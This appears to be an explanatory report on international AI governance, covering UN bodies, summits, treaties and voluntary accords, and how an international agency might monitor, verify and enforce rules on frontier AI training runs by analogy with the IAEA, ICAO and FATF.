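# When a global AI body with enforcement powers might be needed

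## How states deal with AI risk together today

International AI governance consists of the treaties, UN bodies, summits and written promises through which states, and increasingly companies, try to manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) together. Most of it is only a few years old. It takes a dialogue-based approach, relying on shared scientific assessment, regular talks and voluntary commitments. There is no worldwide enforcement body, meaning an organisation with the power to check whether AI developers follow binding rules and to impose consequences if they do not.

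In 2024 an advisory body to UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue on AI. It advised against creating an enforcement body yet, but said one might one day be needed if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) credit the advisory body's report with helping to create both the panel and the dialogue. At the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

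### Why the risks cross borders

Developers in a few countries build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, and offer them over the internet to users almost anywhere. A criminal in one country can therefore use a model from a second country to break into a bank in a third. In November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados agreed that a frontier lab should have to pay if one of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked a Barbadian bank, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the lab's models in an emergency. Barbados can pass laws for its own banks and users, but it has little control over how a foreign company trains and tests a model.

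Many of the countries exposed to AI risks are also the least able to respond. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Global Issues traces this comparison to the World Development Report 2026. Gill added that many governments cannot test models that others have built. Models also perform less well, and can be less safe, in many of the languages spoken in poorer countries.

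The rules of states that host frontier developers do not reach competitors abroad. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a signed declaration published by the French presidency, concluded that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. At a summit in New Delhi, Guterres said that no nation can fully grasp the implications of AI on its own (Islands Business, *AI governance redefined to make human oversight count*).

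### Binding and non-binding agreements

A binding agreement, usually a treaty, creates duties under international law. Governments negotiate and sign a text. Each state then ratifies it, often after a vote in parliament, and the treaty enters into force once enough states have done so. A non-binding agreement, such as a declaration, a pledge or a code of conduct, records what its signers intend to do. A signer who ignores it may damage its reputation but breaks no law. Resolutions of the UN General Assembly are a mixed case because the Assembly can set up UN bodies and give them work, but for the most part it can only recommend action to states.

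Governments can agree on non-binding texts in weeks, without ratification. Companies can also sign them, which they cannot ordinarily do with a treaty.

The legal form of an international arrangement does not determine whether anyone can carry out inspections or impose penalties, so these need to be checked separately. A treaty can bind its parties without providing for either, while a voluntary scheme may let outside auditors in. National laws and the European Union's AI Act do carry penalties, but each applies only to companies active in a particular territory or market.

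### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The two main UN institutions for AI are the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly set out their mandates in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The UN's scientific panel on AI has forty experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees may not serve, and every member must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year the panel writes one summary report, along with shorter thematic briefs where it sees a need. The summary report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger and the evidence for it but not tell governments what to do. The panel works from "existing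 research", which means it depends on what companies, governments and academics choose to publish. The General Assembly gave it no right to demand data or to test a model itself.

The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. It lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. The panel presents its report there. The agenda includes safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, open-source software and the gap in capacity between rich and poor countries. The co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each session.

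In 2027 the co-chairs of the second Dialogue are to consult governments to seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. These consultations will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to the panel and the Dialogue. The review will take place during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, and states may also decide there whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

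Both institutions deal only with civilian AI. Other forums deal with military uses. One of them, a group of governmental experts, is still discussing a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Hickok and colleagues.

The Assembly appointed the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates, for terms beginning in February 2026. This time it held a vote, with 117 in favour and two against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. In June the panel warned that AI could do catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious use, according to a timeline in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, published by UNRIC, the UN's regional information centre for Western Europe. The panel's Preliminary Report came out at the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Hickok and colleagues found in it evidence of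 human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions, as well as the case for guardrails. Guterres later highlighted another of its findings, that safeguards lag behind the technology's capabilities, as EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes. A thematic brief on how countries can build the capacity to test AI systems in their own languages followed on 22 November.

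The Geneva meeting's clearest achievement was probably its attendance. allAfrica reports Guterres as saying that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined a discussion on AI. He also announced a child safety pledge, an environmental transparency initiative, a fund for AI and a capacity-building network, which by November had 27 centres in five regions. Judging by their subjects, these programmes are meant to provide assistance and encourage disclosure. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can inspect or punish anyone, and the Assembly did not design them to do so.

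### The AI summits

Governments have also met outside the UN, at a series of summits that the United Kingdom began in November 2023. UNRIC's report *Secretary-General* describes the first as two days of talks among governments, leading AI companies, civil society groups and researchers on how to reduce AI's risks through international coordination. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, companies made Frontier Safety Commitments. France hosted the third in February 2025 and India the fourth in February 2026, which UN India describes as the first in the global South.

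The agenda of these meetings has widened, as their names suggest. Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. In Paris, Guterres spoke about development and the danger of a world of "haves and have-nots" (UNECA, *Secretary-General, at Action Summit, urges working together so AI expedites sustainable development*, 2025). A broader agenda gives more countries a reason to come, but it leaves less time to discuss the dangers of the most capable models.

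AI summits have no permanent inspectorate, and the declarations and company pledges made at them are voluntary. Participants can ask at the next summit whether a company kept its pledge, but they cannot compel an answer or penalise a breach.

### The Council of Europe convention

Most international arrangements on AI risk are voluntary. The main exception is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. It binds the states that ratify it once it is in force, which requires five ratifications, including at least three from Council members. Signatories include the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the United States.

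A framework convention sets general aims and procedures and leaves much of the detail for later. Parties to the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI must ensure that the use of AI respects principles such as transparency, accountability and non-discrimination, must assess risks and impacts, and must give people a way to challenge decisions that harm their rights. These duties cover public authorities and private entities acting on their behalf. Each party has room to choose its own measures for other companies. The treaty does not cover national defence, and it largely exempts activities that protect national security.

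The convention is binding, but no international body enforces it. Its member states meet in a Conference of the Parties, which uses reports and discussion to monitor how they carry it out. The Conference cannot send inspectors into a company or fine a state, and national authorities do the practical work of supervision. The convention was also meant to address discrimination, disinformation and threats to public institutions more than the panel's concern, which is the loss of control over a frontier model.

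### The White House accord

Several of the most important AI developers are American, so an arrangement within the United States matters to other countries too. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of large AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), from the Associated Press, is the fullest account.

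The companies promised "robust internal controls" and an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board is to evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. Some companies were already doing some of this or had already promised to. The signers said it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

Of the current arrangements, the voluntary accord between Trump and top AI leaders comes closest to providing for inspection, because an outsider would examine a company's controls. But the company works with its own auditor, and the findings go to its own directors. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies would be "policing each other". He also planned a board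 of about ten people to oversee it. Companies that fail to comply face no legal penalty. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing and pointed to recent hacking incidents involving AI.

A week earlier, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The channel would let the two governments talk in an emergency, but it would not let either check what the other's developers are doing. Trump made clear that he did not want to cooperate much further.

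### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Governments and developers signed the same text, which Government.nl published in full as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The signers' commitments vary in strength by subject. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down the models within their control, including during training and internal use. They also commit to disclosing what their models can do, where they fail and what risks are known. They make a weaker promise on outside testing, which they will support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The passage on serious incidents is weaker still, because the signers only "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring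 whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments commit to confidential channels through which employees can raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

Counts of the Paris Call's signers differ, and the number has risen. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch government listed nine countries and nine companies on 10 November. Two weeks later, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta were absent at the launch, although the US Treasury Secretary had joined the discussion.

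The Call leaves oversight with "competent national authorities". It creates no international inspectorate and sets no penalty for breaking a promise. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc observes that the signers set no shared limits on risk. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to enter a market. That would create a kind of sanction, but individual governments would have to write it into their own law.

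By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a parallel initiative by Norway and Finland, the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". It is also a call and has no inspectors.

### Guterres's proposal in Barbados

The latest proposal came on 23 November 2026, at a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown. Guterres asked states to develop within a year "a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management", with "independent and credible oversight" (AFP, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The UN's news report, carried by allAfrica, lists the intended contents: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise put these into practice.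 Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

As it stands, the proposed "oversight" gives nobody the power to inspect or punish. In a briefing three days before the summit, reproduced by Global Issues, Gill said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation." Countries would use it to build up their own safety arrangements. In his public remarks, Guterres did not say who would carry out the independent oversight, whether a developer could refuse it, or what would happen if one did.

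The summit produced no negotiated agreement, and the organisers had not planned one. Its Call to Action focuses on investment in AI capacity in the global South, and military AI was again off the agenda. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will be in office for most of the year he has allowed for the framework. States had not yet chosen that successor when he spoke.

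## The argument for a stronger body, step by step

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a United Nations report, makes the fullest official case for starting with talks and adding powers later. The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence wrote it. Guterres convened this group of experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society in October 2023, and Gill, the UN envoy, was a member. The body's terms of reference required it to consider the possible functions, form and timing of a new international agency for AI. It received more than 250 written submissions and held 18 sessions on particular subjects with over 500 experts. The final report is a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point.

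The members made seven recommendations. Besides the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, they proposed an exchange for technical standards, a network for building skills and capacity, a global fund, a framework for training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate the rest. The OECD notes that governments took up several of these in the Global Digital Compact.

The members did not include an agency among their seven recommendations. The consultations had made clear, they wrote, that the case for one with reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement powers "has not been made thus far". Governments had also shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. The members also limited their recommendations to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

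"If the risks of AI become more serious, and more concentrated," the members wrote at the end of the report, states might have to consider a stronger institution with the powers the members had just declined to recommend. The wording is cautious and inconsistent. In the executive summary, growing risks "may" change the members' calculations, while in the main text they "will". The difference may just be loose editing, but it leaves unclear how firmly the members meant it.

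### The seven steps

This reasoning amounts to an argument for escalation, in which states begin with talks on AI and create a body with enforcement powers if the risks pass certain thresholds. The advisory body did not number its premises, so the steps below reconstruct the argument from its passages on the AI office and on a possible agency.

1. An international body's powers should match the risk and what states will support.
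2. In 2024 nobody had made the case for an agency with enforcement powers, and states had little appetite for one.
3. States should therefore begin with a scientific panel and regular talks.
4. If the risks become more serious and more concentrated, talks will not be enough.
5. A body with enforcement powers would then reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.
6. States can recognise the change in time to act on it.
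7. States should therefore keep watch and be ready to escalate.

The advisory body argued openly for some of these steps and only implied others. It used the history of nuclear weapons to support the claim that talks will stop being enough, concluding that good norms are necessary but do not regulate effectively by themselves. It added that a global mechanism might become essential if states wanted to enforce red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that they prohibit everywhere. The members did not estimate what an agency would cost or how much safer it would make people, so step 5 rests mostly on the example of older agencies.

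They did not define "concentrated" either. They probably meant that the danger would come from a small number of identifiable systems or developers. Serious risks would then give states a reason to want inspectors, who would know where to go because the risks were concentrated. In 2024 the members saw AI as too diffuse for a close copy of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. They called AI "an amorphous term" with extremely wide applications, and pointed out that weaponised AI, unlike nuclear weapons, would be neither expensive to build nor difficult to hide.

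### Facts and values

Step 1 is a value judgement about how to use power. Someone who cares most about avoiding a catastrophe could want a body stronger than the present evidence warrants, as a precaution, while someone who puts national sovereignty first could want it weaker than the risk warrants.

Step 1 has a further difficulty, because risk can grow without an increase in political support. If the danger grows and governments still do not want an agency, only the risk half of the premise is a reason for more powers. The advisory body did not say whether risk or support should count for more. It wrote that member states would make any decision to begin a formal process, so in practice the outcome depends on their support.

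Step 2 is a factual claim about 2024, although whether someone has "made the case" for an agency depends on how much evidence a person demands. The claim is also dated. According to Xinhua, participants at the Bridgetown summit in November 2026 called for stronger institutions to manage and respond to AI risks, and for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. That is more support than the advisory body found, though the participants' calls did not include a request for inspectors.

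The claims that talks will fail once the risks have grown (step 4) and that states will see the change in time (step 6) are predictions about how governments and companies behave, and evidence from other treaties can bear on them. Step 5 combines a factual claim, that an agency would reduce the risk, with a judgment that its drawbacks are acceptable. That judgment depends on how people weigh safety against money, slower research, the exposure of trade secrets and the loss of national control, so people who agree on every forecast about an agency could still disagree about whether to build it.

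Steps 3 and 7 are recommendations that depend on the steps before them. Step 3, the advice to begin with a panel and talks, depends only on the first two steps. A person can accept it and reject everything after it, for instance because they think an agency would never work. Step 7, the advice to be ready to escalate, depends on much more, including two forecasts that nobody could test in 2024.

### What the agency would do

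The advisory body preferred to settle what an institution should do before choosing one to copy. In its interim report of December 2023 it had already proposed seven functions for international AI governance, among them scanning the horizon for risks and supporting collaboration on data, computing power and talent, as set out in the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023). For an agency, the final United Nations report lists six possible functions:

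- writing safety standards and norms and promoting their use;
- monitoring AI systems that could threaten international peace and security, or cause grave breaches of human rights or humanitarian law;
- receiving and investigating reports of incidents and misuse, and reporting serious breaches;
- verifying that parties keep their international obligations;
- coordinating accountability, emergency responses and remedies after safety incidents;
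- promoting cooperation on the peaceful uses of AI.

The list contains no power to fine a company, shut down a data centre or penalise a state. The members included enforcement when they described the stronger institution in general terms, but not when they itemised its work. Their examples suggest that they expected states to do the enforcing. The IAEA inspects and reports, and its findings carry weight because the UN Security Council may act on them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards that take effect because states can refuse access to their markets. An AI agency on these lines would detect breaches and trigger consequences that states would impose. It would be cheaper and less threatening to governments than a body with penalties of its own, but useless against any state that the others were unwilling to punish.

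Verification also requires rules to check compliance against. No worldwide treaty currently sets safety obligations for frontier developers, so states would have to agree on those obligations as well as on who inspects.

The monitoring function would go further than anything the UN does on AI today. Systems that threaten peace and security or breach humanitarian law are often military, but the members wanted even their proposed AI office to focus on civilian uses. If states limited the UN's AI work to civilian uses, the agency could not do some of the work on the list.

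### The warning about waiting

Under the escalation argument, states would wait until the risks have grown before creating a stronger body. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 206 of the same chapter, where the advisory body warned that a response may come too late if it waits for a threat to emerge, because AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque.

The members' answer was that continued scientific assessment and dialogue would keep the world from being surprised. They suggested a "watching brief", in which experts would watch for emerging dangers and the panel would commission research on when to escalate. But a government can see a danger coming and still have no means of dealing with it. For step 6 to hold, the time between the first convincing sign and the harm itself must be longer than the time states need to agree on rules, ratify them, and hire and train inspectors. The advisory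 body did not estimate either period. ICAO takes about two years on average to adopt a new standard, according to *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a United Nations University working paper (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023). ICAO already has a treaty, staff and nearly every country as a member, while a new agency would start with none of these.

Opacity is a separate obstacle, because a developer that withholds a dangerous result from the panel also delays the sign that states are waiting for.

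The members may have meant that states should act on rising risk, before a threat is present, which would remove the contradiction. One of the thresholds they offered, the prospect that someone will develop an uncontrollable system, would allow an early start. But the case for an agency would then rest on a forecast, and governments already had forecasts of that kind in 2024, when, by the advisory body's own account, the case had not been made. States that act early have weaker evidence that the agency is needed, but waiting for stronger evidence might leave them no time to build it.

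The monitoring arrangements are also more limited than the members recommended. They wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year, with governments voluntarily sharing incidents that had overwhelmed their agencies, and the panel to publish research digests every quarter. The General Assembly made both the dialogue and the panel's main report yearly, and that report cannot recommend an agency. Guterres said in Barbados that the ability to govern AI must evolve as quickly as the technology (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). It will be hard to meet that standard with a yearly cycle.

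### Rival proposals

Four years before the advisory body, Olivia Erdélyi, a legal scholar, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist, proposed a similar plan in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (2020). Their International Artificial Intelligence Organisation would start as an informal forum that issued non-binding recommendations and standards, and it could take on a regulatory role as international support grew.

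They arrived at this by weighing six trade-offs between formal and informal institutions, such as binding commitments against flexibility, and collective oversight against national autonomy. The long-run considerations mostly favoured a formal body. Countries have much to gain by breaking AI rules and violations are hard to detect, so strong oversight and enforcement would "probably be indispensable" in the end. The conditions of 2020 favoured an informal one. States were wary of sharing information about a technology that could change their fortunes, and reluctant to hand over decisions that affected national security. Nobody could yet say which problems the rules would have to solve.

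Speed was also a reason to start with non-binding rules, since governments can agree on them quickly. The advisory body cited speed to warn against waiting. Both points can hold, because if non-binding rules are quick to agree and binding ones slow, states have reason to adopt the non-binding rules immediately and to start early on the binding ones.

The deeper difference is that Erdélyi and Goldsmith expected stronger powers to follow once states had gained expertise and agreed on what they wanted, while the advisory body made danger the trigger. If danger rose without agreement, the advisory body would have grounds to reconsider an agency, but Erdélyi and Goldsmith's condition would not be met. They were also less sure that escalation would happen at all. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade gradually became the World Trade Organization, but they noted that the Basel Committee, which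 coordinates banking supervision, has succeeded while staying informal. They accepted that an existing organisation such as the OECD or UNESCO might take on the role, as long as governments led it and could later make it more formal.

Writing for the advisory body shortly before Guterres convened it, Hausenloy and Dennis argued that the UN should build norms and consensus and stay out of technical regulation, because it lacked the expertise for anything else. Only about 2 per cent of UN agendas between 1980 and 2015 concerned science and technology. In 2023 a few dozen leading experts were doing the world's evaluations of AI models, and there was no agreed standard for an inspector to apply. An agency launched in those conditions could distract from national regulation, and if it overreached, the states and companies that mattered most might dismiss the UN altogether. Step 5 therefore has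 to account for the risk that a failed agency could leave states cooperating less than before.

Hausenloy and Dennis still wanted penalties, but they wanted national governments to impose them, using guidelines and model laws drafted by the UN. The penalties would include fines tied to a company's revenue, bans on illegal AI services, and export controls on computing hardware for repeat offenders. A company that faced exclusion from several large markets at once would have a strong reason to comply. States would not have to create a new inspectorate, but the plan depends on enough large markets passing similar laws, and a developer's home government could still protect it. Hausenloy and Dennis also granted that a global framework with audits and enforcement authority may eventually come, after years of building capacity and trust. They therefore disagree with the escalation argument mostly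 about who should hold the powers in the meantime. If they are right that the groundwork takes years, states that wait for a clear warning before starting it will probably be late.

Escalation need not end in a single agency. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Klein and Patrick (2024) instead expected a "regime complex", a patchwork of overlapping institutions with no authority over one another. They gave three reasons why this suits AI. Governments need to make progress in several areas at once, from scientific understanding to military use. A regime complex lets them choose different members for different problems. It also lets them move ahead without a treaty, which for many AI issues was out of reach in the short and medium term.

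Klein and Patrick thought broad agreement would be hardest to reach on security. They expected states to begin there with codes of conduct, voluntary export controls and confidence-building measures, such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up during the Cold War. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is also a confidence-building measure.

Klein and Patrick acknowledged that a patchwork with nobody in charge can leave gaps and duplicate work, and that dissatisfied countries can turn to whichever forum suits them. Such gaps would matter most in the situation that step 4 describes, where a few developers pose a severe danger and one uncooperative host country could undo everyone else's restraint. A single agency does not solve this by itself, because the same country could refuse to join it. Klein and Patrick also showed that enforcement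 can work without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, is an informal body, yet private banks tend to cut their exposure to countries on its blacklist. The advisory body cited the same example. Its recommendations for 2024 were in effect a regime complex with a small coordinating office, so the two sides disagree only about what should follow if the danger grows.

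Others have wanted a strong body from the start. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and found that those built around enforcement were particularly common. In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI called for an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Guterres endorsed the idea soon afterwards, more than a year before his own advisory body declined to recommend an agency. PauseAI, a campaign group, proposed an agency that would have to approve new training runs above a certain size. The most far-reaching of these proposals, by the scholar Reinmar Nindler, would let the Security Council back the agency with force in extreme cases.

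Some of these plans use thresholds differently. The OpenAI founders also proposed a threshold, a level of capability above which a developer would come under the authority's inspection, but the authority would already exist when someone reached it. In the escalation argument, crossing a threshold is the reason to start creating the agency. The OpenAI plan depends less on recognising the danger in time, but states would have to pay for inspectors, and accept them, before anyone could show that they were needed.

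## What monitoring, verification and enforcement powers are

"Enforcement powers" is used loosely for several powers, and few organisations hold all of them. ICAO audits the aviation authorities of almost every country, but only national regulators can ground planes, and they can ground a whole fleet without asking ICAO. The powers that matter for AI are collecting reports, monitoring, verification, finding a breach, recommending a response, imposing a penalty and physically preventing an act.

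### An undeclared training run

Suppose states have signed a treaty on frontier AI and created an agency to oversee it. Members must declare in advance every training run (the computation that produces a model) that will use more than an agreed amount of compute, the processing power of specialised chips. A company in Country A, a member state, starts a three-month run above that amount and tells nobody abroad.

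The agency's mildest power is to collect reports. Companies tell their governments what they plan to train, and governments pass the declarations on to the agency. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) puts self-reporting at the least intrusive end of the range and compares it to the Paris Agreement on climate change. If Country A declares four training runs and leaves out a fifth, nobody at the agency can tell from the declaration that one is missing. Reports from other parties make such omissions harder. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) would require data-centre operators to account for the chips they buy and to report customers who train frontier models. The operator would then have to hide the run as well, although this adds little if the company owns the data centre.

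Monitoring means the agency keeps gathering information, whether or not anyone has declared anything. Its staff might compare chip sales with declared activity and notice that a site in Country A has far more chips than its declared work needs. Trager and colleagues suggested exploring a registry of AI chips, each with its own identification number, which would make this comparison easier. The extra chips would only be grounds for suspicion, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for millions of users. Country A can obstruct monitoring by withholding its records, and a company can evade it by buying chips through a reseller or splitting a training run among several sites, each too small to attract attention.

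Foreign intelligence services might know more than inspectors do. After the Gulf War revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the IAEA decided to consider intelligence from member states. According to Trager and colleagues, the agency let only a few staff see this intelligence and punished leaks, so that governments would risk sharing it.

The agency has to verify its suspicion with evidence. Its inspectors ask to see the site's logs and hardware and compare them with what Country A declared. They cannot force their way in, so they need the government's consent. The government could refuse, cite military secrecy, or agree to a visit and then postpone it until the run is over. A treaty can discourage refusal by counting it against the state. In aviation, for example, a state that does not answer one of ICAO's "mandatory information requests" fully and on time can receive an adverse finding for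 that alone.

Somebody then has to decide whether the evidence amounts to a breach. At the IAEA, inspectors report what they found and a board of member governments makes that decision. With a board like that, Country A could argue that the company had carried out several small runs, or that the project was military and outside the treaty. Its allies could vote the finding down. Technical staff would be harder to pressure if they decided instead, but governments might feel less bound by their decision.

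If the board finds a breach, it can recommend that Country A suspend the run and let outsiders test the model, and that other members stop selling Country A chips if it refuses. Once the board has a majority, little else can block a recommendation, but nobody has to follow it.

Penalties come from whoever controls money, goods or legal rights. Country A's regulator can fine the company or withdraw its licence, other governments can stop chip exports or block the company's products, and the UN Security Council can order sanctions. The agency itself could probably do little more than suspend Country A's vote or cut off technical help. Any of the others may decide not to act. Country A may not want to hurt its leading AI company, and its trading partners may want to keep trading with it.

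None of this physically stops the run. Someone would have to cut the power or seize the chips, and in Country A only the government and the site's operator can lawfully do that. A foreign state could try sabotage or force, at the risk of war. The run may also finish before the board meets, and a penalty may then come too late, because running a model takes much less compute than training it, and a capable state could steal a copy.

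Prevention is therefore more practical before a run begins. Under the licensing system that Trager and colleagues describe, a data centre would break the law by supplying compute to an unlicensed project. A national regulator would issue or refuse the licences.

### Referral to the Security Council

The imaginary agency can establish a breach but needs others to act on it. States have mostly handled this by referring cases to the UN Security Council, restricting access to markets, or publishing lists of countries that don't meet the standards.

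The IAEA relies on the Security Council for enforcement. According to the United Nations, 182 states have signed comprehensive agreements to accept the IAEA's safeguards, which are its accounting, monitoring and inspections. When a state breaks such an agreement, the IAEA's board can report it to the Council.

The Council does not have to act on the report. Nine of its fifteen members must vote to take up the matter, and nobody can veto that vote. The Council can then call on the state to comply. If it decides that the situation threatens international peace, it can order sanctions, which bind every UN member, or authorise force. These decisions need nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them by voting against them, even when the sanctions would be against itself.

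Referral's one large advantage over trade rules and public lists is that the Council can bind states that never joined the agency. If Country A were a small state without a powerful ally, the Council could order all countries to stop selling it chips.

The veto matters more for AI than this example suggests, because most frontier developers are in the United States or China. An agency could not use the Security Council against either country, or probably against a close ally of one. The permanent members share an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other states. Trager and colleagues thought their interests in AI regulation were less aligned, though they expected all five to want to avoid a global catastrophe and to keep smaller actors from acquiring the means to threaten them. They also called referral to the Council "highly politicized" and too slow for a technology that changes so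 quickly.

The record is uneven even for nuclear material, as the cases of North Korea, Iran and Syria show. In Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of essays by outside experts, the political scientist Julia Morse notes that the UN Security Council rarely authorises force, even after serious violations. She doubts that legal penalties will change a government's mind when it believes its core security is at stake. Some governments already see frontier AI as a matter of core security.

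### Losing access to markets

States enforce civil aviation standards without the Security Council. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards for its 193 member states. A new standard needs approval from two-thirds of ICAO's 36-member Council, and it then takes effect unless a majority of member states object. A state can notify ICAO that its own rules will differ from the standard, but other states may later refuse approvals to its airlines.

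ICAO audits governments rather than airlines, using a standard set of questions about each state's laws, staff, licensing, inspections and accident investigations. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily, and anyone can compare scores in ICAO's *USOAP Results*. By January 2025 the audit programme had covered 187 states, which oversee 99 per cent of international air traffic.

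ICAO's most serious finding is a "significant safety concern", which means that a state is creating an immediate risk to international flights by letting an airline or airport keep operating below minimum standards. ICAO sends the technical details to every member state, then does little more than follow up on repairs to the system.

Governments impose the consequences of failing to meet ICAO standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether other countries meet them, and can ban airlines from countries that do not from operating in the United States. The European Union and China have related rules, and China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. A government can also act alone and at once. In 2015, after a Russian charter flight from Sharm el Sheikh crashed in the Sinai desert, the United Kingdom stopped all flights to and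 from that airport. A country that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets therefore has to satisfy several governments.

It is harder to tell how much this has improved safety. Accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold, according to Trager and colleagues, but aircraft and navigation also improved greatly. The audits offer more direct evidence. Nigeria scored 70.12 per cent in 2023, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). After ICAO's team returned in April 2026 to check what Nigeria had fixed, the score rose to 91.45 per cent, as Logistafrica's *Nigeria* reports. Nigeria's government evidently cared about the result. However, the score measures how well a state supervises aviation, and is only weak evidence of how many crashes that supervision prevents.

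Other states have been slower. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* gives an average score of 68.67 per cent for 2022 to 2024, a quarter of a century after the audits began. States did worst at resolving the safety problems they had found, scoring 57.14 per cent on this part of the audit, which includes taking enforcement action. An AI agency that audited governments would probably find the same pattern, since passing a law is easier than using it against a powerful company.

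States can also delay inspections. ICAO postponed ten audits and other checks between 2022 and 2024 because the states concerned asked it to, and in 2025 it postponed its audit of the Philippines for the same reason. Little is lost when an aviation audit is delayed by a year, because the aviation authority will still be there, but after a year's delay in Country A the training run would be over.

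Market access has also worked less well outside safety. When ICAO agreed a scheme to offset and reduce airlines' carbon emissions, China and Russia declined to join its voluntary phase, which runs until the end of 2026, arguing that the scheme's targets were unfair to developing countries. The European Union has threatened to apply its own emissions trading scheme to foreign airlines if members do not carry out ICAO's on time. David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz, who describe this dispute in the Microsoft collection, credit ICAO's success in safety partly to every member having a stake in it, but governments are less united about the risks of AI.

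A ban also gives a country less protection from an AI model than from an unsafe airline, whose planes it keeps out of the country's airspace. If the country bans a product built on Country A's undeclared model, the company loses sales, but criminals can still use the model to attack the country's hospitals from abroad. The ban works only as a deterrent, and only on a company or country that wants to sell there.

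### Peer review and public lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body, has 39 members and a wide network of associated countries. Governments in some 200 economies have taken up its recommendations, although it has no treaty and controls no market from which it could exclude countries.

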